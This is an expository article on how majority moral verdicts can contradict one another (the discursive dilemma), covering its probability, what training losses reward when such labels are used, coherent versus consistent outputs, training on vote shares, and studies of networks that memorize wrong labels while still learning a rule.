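# What neural networks learn from moral verdicts that contradict one another

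## Majority verdicts that contradict one another

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs come close to answers that people supplied beforehand, called labels. To train a network on moral questions, developers can describe cases in words, ask several people for a yes or no verdict on each, and use the majority's verdict as the label.

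When several questions are logically connected, a group can reach majority verdicts that cannot all be correct, even though each member answered consistently. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars, who noticed it in courts with several judges, call it the doctrinal paradox. A network trained on such verdicts must still answer each question, and it is not obvious how it will do so. It may memorize the contradictory labels one at a time, or contradict some of them to keep its own answers consistent. It may also learn to predict what a majority would say, including the contradictions, or follow no single rule.

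### Three judges and a man who did not help

A man passes a stranger in trouble and does not stop. Three judges each decide whether he had a duty to help, whether no other duty outweighed it, and whether he acted wrongly. All three accept a linking rule, a logical relation between the answers: he acted wrongly if and only if he had the duty and no other duty outweighed it.

| | Duty to help? | No other duty outweighed it? | Acted wrongly? |
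|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent with the rule. Judge B thinks the man had somewhere more important to be, and Judge C thinks he owed the stranger nothing. The bottom row is inconsistent with the rule because the majority accepts both conditions for wrongdoing but denies that the man did wrong.

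The verdicts conflict because different people make up the two majorities. A and B form the majority on the first question and A and C on the second, so only A belongs to both. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives this explanation for a contract case with the same pattern of votes, taken from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which a defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it. There can even be no one who belongs to every majority. In another of the paper's examples, three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, but all three vote against giving up the pay rise.

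Under a rule that requires both conditions, the majority can contradict itself only by accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion. If most judges said that the man acted wrongly, those same judges would also have accepted both premises, so the majority's verdicts would be consistent. Under a rule with "or", the majority can contradict itself only in the opposite way, by rejecting both premises and accepting the conclusion. Suppose that a man is excused if and only if he was ignorant or someone coerced him. If one judge finds ignorance, a second finds coercion, and a third finds neither, the majority rejects each excuse but still excuses him.

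Majority verdicts can also contradict one another when judges rank acts, without any premises or conclusion. For example, three judges might rank three acts from worst to least bad. Judge A's order is broken promise, lie, theft; Judge B's is lie, theft, broken promise; and Judge C's is theft, broken promise, lie. A majority then ranks the broken promise as worse than the lie (A and C), the lie as worse than the theft (A and B), and the theft as worse than the broken promise (B and C), which forms a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that they and the discursive dilemma are instances of one structure. In both, each judge's yes-or-no answers satisfy a logical constraint, but the majority answers violate it. If the questions are "promise worse than lie?", "lie worse than theft?"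 and "promise worse than theft?", the ranking example gives the same table as the example of the man who did not help, apart from the order of the judges.

### Why it takes three sentences, and why another voting rule does not help

Two majority verdicts can never contradict each other on their own, because any two majorities drawn from the same group share at least one member, who consistently holds both verdicts. With three verdicts the argument fails, since three majorities need not have a member in common. Grandi shows that majority voting is safe, meaning that its verdicts never contradict one another, exactly when the linking rule is equivalent to a list of conditions that each mention at most two of the sentences. "Whatever is obligatory is permissible" passes this test, but the rule about the man who did not help and the rule that "worse than" carries over from one pair to the next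 both fail. A linked triple, three questions under one rule that fails, is therefore the smallest setting in which majority verdicts can contradict one another. The test is much harder to apply to a large collection of questions with many links. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, prove that deciding whether a set of questions is safe is typically highly intractable, at least in the worst case.

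A natural thought is that majority voting is simply the wrong way to combine verdicts. List and Pettit proved that the problem reaches well beyond it. Take at least two judges and a set of questions that includes two independent sentences, the sentence that both are true, and its denial. They ask for a procedure that turns the judges' answers into collective ones and that meets the following conditions:

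- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of judges, provided that each judge's own answers are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which judge gave which set of answers.
- Systematicity: the collective answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee collective answers that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is more controversial than the other conditions. But it describes fairly well how labels are usually made, with a separate vote on each question and the same threshold for all. Groups that insist on consistency must give something up, for example by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by leaving some questions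 undecided.

Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, shows that for rules of the "both conditions" kind, letting a procedure fail occasionally gains very little. A procedure that is almost always consistent, and almost always settles each question on that question's votes alone, must resemble one of two unattractive procedures: one that practically always rejects one of the premises, or one that says yes only when every member of some fixed group does. The result assumes that every consistent set of answers is equally likely. The failure rate it rules out also shrinks with the square of the number of voters, so for large groups it excludes only procedures that hardly ever fail.

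### How often majorities contradict themselves

An impossibility theorem shows that contradictions can occur, but they may still be very rare. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated their probability in a simple model. Under a "both conditions" rule, a consistent judge accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. In the model, every judge has the same fixed probabilities of giving these four responses, and the judges answer independently.

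With three judges, the contradiction occurs only when there is one judge of each of the first three types, as in the table above. Its probability is therefore six times the product of those three types' probabilities. If all four responses are equally likely, this is 6 × 0.25³, or 9.4%. The maximum is about 22%, which occurs when nobody rejects both premises and the other three responses are equally likely.

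In large groups, by contrast, the fraction of judges who say yes is close to the probability that each judge says yes. Suppose that each judge accepts each of two premises with probability 0.6, and that the two answers are independent. Then about 60% accept the first premise and about 60% accept the second, but only about 36% (0.6 × 0.6) accept both and so say that the man acted wrongly. The majority accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. The same happens for any shared probability between 0.5 and about 0.707, the square root of 0.5, above which more than half of the judges accept both premises. List derives this range for judges who are somewhat better than chance at recognizing two true premises, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on moral questions having true answers.

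Small changes in the mix of responses matter a great deal, as a selection of List's figures shows.

| Judges accepting both / first only / second only / neither | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11% | 32% | 71% | over 99% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 1% |

With a panel of three, the rows hardly differ, and roughly one linked triple in ten is contradictory. Adding judges does not reliably reduce the rate of contradictions, since it drives it towards zero in one row and towards 100% in another. Linking rules with more premises widen the range of acceptance probabilities that produces contradictions in large groups. That range runs from 0.5 to about 0.79 with three independent premises, and to about 0.87 with five.

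The predicted rate of contradiction depends mostly on the assumption that a judge's answers to the two premises are unrelated, which is doubtful for moral verdicts. Someone inclined to blame the man will probably both find a duty and dismiss his reasons for neglecting it. If each premise has 60% support, a correlation above about 0.58 between the two answers means that more than half of judges accept both, and in a large group the contradiction disappears. List notes that it cannot occur under perfect correlation. The rate for real moral questions therefore depends on how strongly the answers are correlated, which the model does not determine.

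Cycles of comparisons seem to be rarer than clashes between premises and conclusions. List reports a robust finding from earlier work that the probability of cycles vanishes as the electorate grows, on plausible assumptions about people's rankings. For the premise-and-conclusion form, he offers only an anecdote. In a 1990 referendum in California, voters accepted two environmental propositions and rejected a third, yet fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had themselves chosen that combination. Had the ballot also asked about the combination as a whole, voters would presumably have rejected it. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extend the theory to judges whose leanings differ and are correlated, with random variation added to each judge's answers. They find that as the group grows, the probability of contradiction either is zero, shrinks towards zero,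 or stays above a fixed level. They also remark that empirical studies are scarce because the classic applications, such as courts, yield few data.

Simulations suggest which kinds of group are prone to inconsistent majority views. In *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) generated artificial debates with 20 propositions connected by arguments. Each debate had 51 simulated members, each with consistent views, whose majority votes determined the group's view. They ran more than 10,000 of these simulations to study diversity and more than 10,000 to study polarisation. They measured diversity as the chance that two members drawn at random belong to different clusters of opinion. Majority views were consistent in 95% of the least diverse groups and 29% of the most diverse. As polarisation increased, the share of groups with consistent majority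 views fell from 92% in the lowest quarter of the scale to between 28% and 30% in the middle, then rose to 79% at the top.

Kopecky and Betz attribute the recovery to the number of opinion clusters. A sharply polarised group has only two, and a large cluster whose members agree on most questions settles the majority's answers to those questions consistently. A scattered group has no such cluster. Their percentages do not apply to a linked triple, which can clash in far fewer ways than 20 interlocking propositions, but the mechanism plausibly does. Majority labels should therefore be fairly consistent in a population split into two opposed moral camps, but not in one with many different moral outlooks.

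List and Pettit describe a related condition that prevents contradictory majorities. Suppose the judges can be lined up, say from strict to lenient, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority then always agrees with the middle judge, whose answers are consistent. The judges of the man who did not help cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Majority verdicts can therefore contradict one another only if the judges differ in more than severity.

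### Whether the verdicts conflict at all

All of this assumes the linking rule. In List's formulation, the rule is one of the sentences the judges vote on, and the contradiction lies in the full set of both premises, the rule, and the denial of the conclusion. Without the rule, the other three can all be true together. Several positions in moral philosophy might lead someone to reject it.

Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas thinks a person can be under two requirements that cannot both be met. If majority verdicts said that the man ought to have helped the stranger, that he ought to have stayed with his sick child, and that he could not have done both, they would clash only under the rule that nobody is ever required to do the impossible. A believer in dilemmas rejects that rule. This belief is less help in resolving the contradiction in the original example. It might lead someone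 to say that the man acted wrongly even though another duty outweighed his duty to help, which breaks the "only if" half of the linking rule, whereas the majority's answers of yes, yes and no break the "if" half.

That pattern better fits the view that no general rule connects verdicts across cases, so neglecting a duty that nothing outweighs is usually wrong but may not be wrong in a particular case. Someone who denies that "worse than" is transitive can accept the cycle of comparisons and hold that the first act is worse than the second, and the second worse than the third, without the first being worse than the third. On any of these views, the corresponding labels are merely surprising, and a network that reproduced them would not be making a mistake.

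The objection is right that labels are jointly inconsistent only relative to a rule linking them, and anyone who calls a set of moral labels contradictory must defend that rule. But it doesn't explain the three-judge case, where every judge followed the rule and the apparent exception came from combining their votes. If people's belief in an exception were the explanation, individual judges would themselves answer yes, yes, no, which anyone who has kept the individual answers can check. The majority verdicts alone can't distinguish an exception that people believe in from one produced by the vote.

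### What reaches the network

A network trained on labels alone is in that second position. Suppose the three majority verdicts on the man who did not help become training examples. Each question has a single label, whereas in ordinary disagreement the same question appears once with a yes and once with a no. A function can therefore fit all three verdicts by returning yes, yes and no for three different inputs. Unless someone adds the linking rule to the training data, the only evidence of it is the pattern of the other labels.

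Fitting those labels therefore reveals little about what the network has learned. To find out, researchers need to test it on held-out cases, which are kept out of training. Many functions match every training label but disagree on held-out cases, and whatever makes a learner arrive at one rather than another is called its inductive bias. A bias towards simple rules might favour the linking rule, if consistent triples far outnumber contradictory ones. It might also favour a rule about how votes add up, since votes produced the labels.

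## What the training loss rewards when labels conflict across cases

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the labels. For a yes-or-no question, the output is usually a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability of yes. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled answer. A network that gives that answer 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.01, one that gives it 0.5 receives 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 receives 4.6. Another loss, squared error, counts yes as 1 and no as 0 and squares the gap between the output and the label. Both losses add up a separate penalty for each question, with no term that compares the answers to linked questions.

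### One question with several labels, and several questions with one label each

Suppose each of the three judges' votes on whether the man had a duty to help becomes a training example. The same input then appears three times, labeled yes twice and no once. A network returns one output for each input, so it cannot match all three labels, however large it is or however long it trains. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is an average of 0.64 per label, at an output of 2/3, and rounding that output to yes gets one of the three labels wrong.

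The majority verdicts of yes, yes and no, by contrast, belong to three different inputs, so a flexible network can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by outputting values near 1, 1 and 0.

The output that minimizes the loss depends on whether the network can tell the cases apart. If it treats ten cases alike, perhaps because the descriptions omit the details that led the judges to different verdicts, it gives all ten the same output. When nine of them are labeled "acted wrongly" and one is not, the loss is lowest if the network assigns that label a probability of 0.9, just as if a single case had received all ten labels. A network that can distinguish the odd case can fit it separately.

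Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a simple version of this situation mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A rule generates most of the training labels, and the rest are random. Their more flexible learners can fit every label, even the random ones, when regularization is close to zero. Regularization discourages complicated functions by adding a penalty, in this case on large weights (the network's adjustable numbers). A positive amount of it can help the learner apply the rule to new inputs while making it lose some of the random labels. Training with this penalty rewards both low loss and simplicity, so it can favour a function that contradicts some labels if following the rule everywhere makes that function simple enough. The model's inputs are random vectors and its exceptions are unrelated to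 one another, which is not true of moral cases and majority votes. The trade-off probably carries over to moral labels, but the model does not show where the balance lies for them.

### How many labels a consistent network must get wrong

If 100 of 1,000 linked triples have jointly inconsistent labels, and no two triples share a question, then a function whose verdicts satisfy the linking rule must contradict at least one label in each of those 100 triples. It makes at least 100 errors on the 3,000 labels, so its accuracy is at most 96.7%. It can reach that figure because changing any one verdict in the inconsistent pattern of yes, yes and no makes the triple consistent.

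If a fraction r of the triples is inconsistent, the ceiling is 1 − r/3. This formula comes from simple counting, not a published theorem. At the 9.4% rate that List's model gives for three judges with equally likely responses, the ceiling is 96.9%. If every triple were inconsistent, it would be 66.7%.

A network that matches 99% of the 3,000 labels makes 30 errors. Those errors can affect at most 30 of the contradictory triples, so the network reproduces the contradiction in at least 70. Any network with accuracy above the ceiling must therefore break the linking rule on some training cases. A network below the ceiling may break it too, because its errors may fall outside the contradictory triples.

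Real questions may belong to more than one triple. Whether the man had a duty to help could bear both on whether he acted wrongly and on whether he owes the stranger an apology. Changing one shared label might then fix several contradictions at once. The minimum number of errors is then the fewest label changes that would make the whole set consistent. It is at least as large as the number of triples in any group of contradictory triples where no two share a question.

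### A network with coherent probabilities

The ceiling applies if the network's yes-or-no verdicts satisfy the rule, but not if its probabilities satisfy it instead.

Probabilities are coherent if some weighted mixture of consistent yes-or-no assignments could produce them. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, credit this characterization to de Finetti. The example of the man who did not help allows four consistent assignments: yes to everything, yes to the first premise alone, yes to the second premise alone, and no to everything. The conclusion is false only if at least one premise is false, so in any mixture of the four, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If a and b are the probabilities of the premises and c is that of the conclusion, then 1 − c ≤ (1 −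 a) + (1 − b), or equivalently c ≥ a + b − 1. A coherent network that gives 0.9 to each premise must give at least 0.8 to the conclusion.

Now suppose that the labels are yes, yes and no, and that a network can produce any coherent probabilities for the triple. The best ones follow from elementary algebra, though the calculation does not come from a published source:

1. Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the network gives to the three labels, so that x = a, y = b and z = 1 − c.
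2. The inequality becomes x + y + z ≤ 2. This makes sense because no consistent assignment matches more than two of the labels, and so no mixture can match more than two on average.
3. The cross-entropy is −ln x − ln y − ln z, or −ln(xyz), which is lowest when the product xyz is largest.
4. When the sum of three positive numbers cannot exceed 2, their product is largest if each is 2/3.

The network therefore gives 2/3 to each premise and 1/3 to the conclusion. Squared error gives the same result, because the shortfalls 1 − x, 1 − y and 1 − z must add up to at least 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/3.

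Rounding these probabilities to verdicts again gives yes, yes, no. A network that is coherent on every triple can thus match all 3,000 labels in the earlier example. Coherence does not reduce its accuracy, but it adds 3 ln(3/2), or 1.22, to the loss for each contradictory triple. If the network fits the other 900 triples perfectly, its average loss over all the labels is just 0.04.

The table gives the cross-entropy of several possible outputs when the labels are yes, yes and no.

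| Probabilities of yes (premise, premise, conclusion) | Coherent? | Rounded verdicts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 1, almost 1, almost 0 | no | yes, yes, no | almost 0 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | yes | yes, yes, no | 1.22 |
| 0.75, 0.75, just over 0.5 | yes | yes, yes, yes | 1.27 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | yes | yes, yes, yes | 4.63 |

The incoherent output has by far the lowest loss. Among coherent outputs, repeating the contradiction has a loss only about 4% lower than narrowly resolving it, so a slight bias from another source, such as regularization, could determine which of the two the network produces. Resolving the contradiction confidently has a loss nearly four times as high.

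The probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 match the three judges' vote shares because they come from an equal mixture of the judges' answers. With a panel of three, a contradiction of this form always comes from that split, so a coherent network would recover the vote shares from the majority labels alone. It would not do so for larger panels. If 60% of a group accept each premise and 36% accept the conclusion, the majority labels are the same, so the network would still give 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

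The argument extends to any number of premises. If a majority accepts n premises but rejects the conclusion that requires all of them, a consistent assignment can match at most n of the n + 1 labels. The best coherent probabilities are then n/(n+1) for each premise and 1/(n+1) for the conclusion. With five premises these are 0.83 and 0.17, which look like fairly confident answers. The total cross-entropy of the contradictory set falls from 1.22 with two premises to 1.09 with five, and approaches 1 as n grows. For a cycle of three comparisons, each "worse than" verdict gets a probability of 2/3, because a ranking can agree with at most two of them.

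### Why the loss does not penalize incoherence here

A well-known theorem seems to suggest that the training loss rewards coherence. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting the probability she actually holds. Predd and colleagues proved that under any such rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty however the facts turn out. They also proved that no coherent forecast has an alternative that always does at least as well.

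In one example, a narrower event cannot happen unless a broader one does. Someone who gives 0.95 to the narrower event and 0.55 to the broader one is incoherent, because the narrower event cannot be more likely. A forecast of 0.6 for the narrower event and 0.9 for the broader one has a lower squared error in every possible case: 0.17 against 0.205 if both happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the broader one does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

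The theorem compares forecasts only on logically possible outcomes, so it does not show that training on moral verdicts pushes a network towards coherence. The next table gives the squared error of a confident, incoherent forecast and of its coherent alternative for each set of correct answers in the left-hand column.

| Answers used for scoring | Forecast 1, 1, 0 | Forecast 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
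| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 0.67 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 0.67 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0.67 |
| no, no, no | 2 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 0 | 0.33 |

The coherent forecast does better in every row that the linking rule allows. The majority labels match the last row, which the rule forbids, and there the incoherent forecast does better. The loss therefore pushes a flexible network away from coherence on contradictory triples.

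A network that cannot tell the contradictory triples from the others must give the same three probabilities to all of them, and the best probability for each question is the frequency of its yes labels. For these frequencies, a + b − 1 − c equals the share of triples labelled yes, yes, no minus the share labelled no, no, no. The frequencies are therefore coherent unless contradictory triples outnumber those labelled no, no, no. If 100 of 1,000 triples are contradictory and 300 are labelled no, no, no, a network could learn the frequencies exactly and remain coherent. But in a large group with independent 60% support for each premise, the majority's labels are contradictory on almost every triple, so the frequencies are incoherent.

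### From coherent probabilities to inconsistent verdicts

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg presented in 1961, shows how coherent probabilities can lead to inconsistent verdicts. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, which seems high enough to justify believing that it will lose. Anyone who believes this of every ticket is committed to believing that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will. The contradiction comes from turning each of these coherent probabilities into a yes or a no.

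Douven and Romeijn's *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* shows that voting has the same mathematical structure as the lottery paradox, with voters in place of possible outcomes and vote shares in place of probabilities. Every possible draw makes exactly one of the statements "this ticket will lose" false, just as each of the three judges disagrees with the majority on exactly one question.

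A stricter threshold for yes and no can prevent the contradiction, but it leaves questions unanswered. Dietrich and List (2018) prove in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* that answers never conflict if each must have a probability above (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of answers that cannot all be true but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. In the example of the man who did not help, k is 3 and the threshold is 2/3. If a network's probabilities for yes are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the likelier answer to each question has a probability of exactly 2/3, which is not above the threshold, so the network would have to leave all three questions open. With n premises, the threshold is n/(n+1), which is also the probability that the best coherent network gives to each contradictory label.

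Changing the threshold is rarely a solution if the network must answer every question. Dietrich and List consider sets of questions that are closed under "not" and "and", apart from trivially small ones. They show that no rule for such a set can decide each question from its own probability alone, leave probabilities of 0 and 1 as they are, and always give complete and consistent answers. Such a rule could turn vote shares into collective verdicts, which would make it a voting procedure that a relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem excludes. A linked triple by itself is too small a set for this result, and a rule can meet the conditions there by answering yes only when the probability is exactly 1 and no otherwise. Since networks of this kind practically never output exactly 1, that rule would in practice answer no to everything.

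Consistent verdicts therefore generally require a procedure that considers several questions together. One such procedure rounds the probability of each premise to a yes or no and deduces the conclusion from those answers. It would conclude that the man acted wrongly, even though the network gives that a probability of only 1/3. Dietrich and List regard giving up the question-by-question approach as the most palatable solution, though they acknowledge drawbacks of this kind. The training loss doesn't supply such a procedure because it is a sum over separate questions, so consistency has to come from the network's inductive bias or from something developers add.

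Researchers therefore need to measure coherence and consistency separately. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, did this for networks trained on an artificial language about orderings. One of their consistency tests requires the probability of a conclusion to be at least the product of the premises' probabilities. They note that this requirement goes beyond the laws of probability. For example, a network that assigns 2/3 to each of two premises and 1/3 to their conclusion is coherent but fails the test, because the product of the premises' probabilities is 4/9. A test of coherence should use the weaker requirement c ≥ a + b − 1, where a and b are the probabilities of the premises and c is that of the conclusion. A test of consistency should use the rounded verdicts.

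### Majority labels, individual votes and vote shares

Developers who keep the individual votes don't have to train on majority labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares the main options on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 online posts that three crowdworkers each classified as hate speech, offensive or normal. One model learns from the majority label. Another learns from the vote shares, so a post with two votes for hate speech and one for offensive has targets of 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. A third has a shared core and a separate output for each of 106 crowdworkers, trained on that person's labels.

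Training on anonymous individual votes minimizes the same expected loss as training on vote shares. If a fraction s of the judges say yes and each training step uses one randomly chosen vote, the expected cross-entropy of an output q is −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q). This is also the cross-entropy when the target is s, and its minimum is at q = s. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) confirms the equivalence for a method that draws one vote per example at the start of each pass through the data. In its experiments on images, the two kinds of training performed equally well when many people's votes were available, but training on single votes worked better when there were few. That could matter for moral labels, since three votes estimate a larger population's view only crudely.

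For linked questions, the training target determines whether the data contain a contradiction. Dietrich and List note that vote shares are always coherent if each judge answers every question consistently, because the shares are an average of consistent assignments. A network trained on vote shares can therefore be coherent and reach the lowest possible loss. Some loss remains because the judges disagree about individual questions, but none of it comes from the linking rule. Majority labels are the shares rounded to yes or no before training, and the function with the lowest loss on them is incoherent. If a network learns the shares and a user asks it for a plain yes or no, the rounding happens after training and the contradiction returns. Using a separate output for each judge also keeps the contradiction out of the training data, because no judge's own labels conflict.

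Training on vote shares does not seem to reduce accuracy, at least on unlinked questions. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared vote shares with majority labels on three datasets, which covered inference between sentences, politeness and image classification. On all three, training on the shares matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on majority labels. It also brought the model's probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers, reducing the KL divergence between them by 32% on average. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target. They measured how well a model fits each item, so their results do not show whether a network trained on shares would keep its probabilities coherent across the premises and conclusion of a new moral case.

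The guarantee of coherence also fails when different people answer different questions, as can easily happen in crowdsourcing. Suppose only Judges A and B vote on whether the man had a duty to help, only A and C on whether no other duty outweighed it, and only B and C on whether he acted wrongly. Each judge is consistent and votes as before, but the shares are now 100%, 100% and 0%, which contradict one another just as the majority labels did. Drawing many judges at random for each question makes this unlikely, because each share then approaches that of the whole population. With only two or three judges per question, the same people need to answer all three linked questions.

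## Memorizing the contradictory verdicts alongside a learned rule

A network can reproduce the labels yes, yes and no for the man who did not help and still follow the linking rule on other cases. Given a similar case outside its training data, it might output yes for both premises and yes for the conclusion that the person acted wrongly. Its function would then follow the rule almost everywhere, with small exceptions at the contradictory training cases.

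This is hard to study with moral labels, because nobody knows in advance what rule a network will extract from them. It is easier with arithmetic, where the rule is known and experimenters can choose exactly which labels break it.

### Correct answers first, wrong labels later

In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. The networks started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge.

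One task was to add two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 2,000 had a random wrong answer that differed from the true sum in every digit. For example, the label for 3536 + 4028 was 6108 instead of 7564.

The other task used "two-hop" questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Separate training sentences stated that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the correct answer is Helen. Of the 6,400 such questions in the training data, 320 had a randomly chosen person as the answer.

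The two-hop task is the one most like a jointly inconsistent triple. The two facts about Adam and Drew correspond to the premises, and the answer to the combined question corresponds to the conclusion. If the label for that question is someone other than Helen, the three training items cannot all be true, even though each has only one label. A wrong sum, by contrast, conflicts with the general rule of addition rather than with any two particular training examples.

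By the end of training, the networks reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and correctly answered nearly all the held-out sums and questions. Together, these results are good evidence of memorization in the sense used here, because a network that gets almost every new sum right would very probably have given the correct answer, 7564, if 3536 + 4028 had been left out of training. Retraining without that example would test this directly.

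The networks learned the rule first and memorized the wrong labels later. By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition network gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of the corrupted sums, even though it had only seen wrong labels for them. It started to replace these answers with the wrong labels only after step 5,000. The two-hop network went through the same stages, but its accuracy on the corrected answers never reached 100%. The rule probably came first because an improvement in how the network adds lowers the loss on 38,000 sums at once, whereas each wrong label needs its own adjustment.

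Networks do not always learn the rule first. Du and colleagues point to "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training set long before it learns the rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that networks learning modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones at the start of training. Stopping training early would therefore not reliably produce a network that follows the rule and ignores the exceptions.

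### Where the correct answer goes

When a network has learned to answer 6108 to a problem whose correct sum is 7564, it could skip the addition and retrieve the memorized label directly, or it could still compute 7564 and then change it to 6108.

To find out, Du and colleagues looked at the network's intermediate results. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. A final step converts the last version of the list into an answer. There are two common ways to read the earlier versions:

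- The logit lens applies the network's own final step to the list from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. It requires no further training.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the lists from one layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

A linear probe can detect information in a form that the network's final step would miss, but it can also learn part of the task itself, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret. For example, a probe on the addition network could get about half of the first digits right just by learning which digit usually goes with each pair of leading digits. Du and colleagues therefore relied on the logit lens for addition and used linear probes for the two-hop questions.

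They focused on the first digit of the sum, which largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit of a corrupted sum, the network completed the true sum almost perfectly.

On the corrupted sums, the logit lens gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time in the second-to-last layer and the memorized wrong digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. In the two-hop network, a probe on a middle layer identified the correct person for over 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% for guessing. So the networks still computed something close to the correct answer, then overwrote it in the late layers. Du and colleagues also trained a larger network from scratch on the addition task, using the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, and the logit lens showed the same two stages.

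Being able to read the correct answer does not show that the network uses it. The two-hop task allows a stronger test. To answer a question about Adam whose answer it has not seen, a network must first work out that his mentor is Drew, but it could memorize a wrong answer by connecting the question directly to the label. Du and colleagues trained probes to identify the intermediate person, removed whatever those probes relied on from the network's numbers, and repeated this until the probes were right less than 10% of the time. When the network then finished its calculation, the probability of the memorized answer fell substantially, especially if the removal was at layer 2, although the correct answers to held-out questions were affected more.

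The memorized answers therefore depended partly on a step they did not logically require. If the same is true of moral labels, a network that has memorized "he did not act wrongly" may still work out that the man had a duty and that nothing outweighed it. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to the input disrupts a memorized answer, the network gives the rule's answer instead. Rewording the man's case might then be enough to change the verdict to "he acted wrongly".

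The exceptions were also spread widely through the networks. When Du and colleagues disabled the components that mattered most for following the rule, accuracy on new questions fell sharply, but recall of the memorized answers fell less. One would not expect this if each wrong label were stored in a single entry of a lookup table, because losing any part of the key would then lose the label.

In the addition network, Du and colleagues could see what had changed inside individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. Many slight changes of this kind together produced the wrong answers. When they restored the neurons' earlier activations, the network largely lost its memorized answers,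 and its accuracy on held-out sums was 100%.

One network can learn the rule and memorize the exceptions because it keeps a shared mechanism for the rule and handles the exceptions with small local distortions that hardly affect other inputs. It needs enough capacity to do this. With 10% wrong labels, a four-layer network answered only 68% of the held-out two-hop questions correctly, so the main two-hop experiments used eight layers.

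### When a rule and its exceptions fit together

The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues lets us calculate how much the exceptions impair learning. Each case in the model is a list of random numbers. The rule multiplies each number by a hidden weight, adds up the results, and gives the label "yes" if the total is positive. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label instead. The coin flip matches the rule half the time, so only a fraction ε/2 of the labels break it. The learner is trained on all the labels, without any indication of which ones came from the coin.

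Farné and colleagues measure two kinds of error:

- The memorization error is the share of coin-flip labels in the training set that the learner fails to reproduce.
- The generalization error is the share of new cases on which the learner's answer differs from the rule's.

Guessing gives 50% on both. Knowing the rule perfectly also gives a memorization error of 50%, because the coin flips are unrelated to the rule.

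The simplest learner in the paper is linear, with one weight for each number in the input. It has the same form as the rule and can learn the rule well, but it cannot make exceptions. In the example that Farné and colleagues plot, no amount of regularization makes both of its errors reasonably low.

The more flexible learners use kernel regression. To answer a new case, they measure its similarity to every training case with a formula called a kernel, multiply each similarity by a weight learned for that training case, and add up the results. Some kernels correspond to a very wide network in which only the last layer learns.

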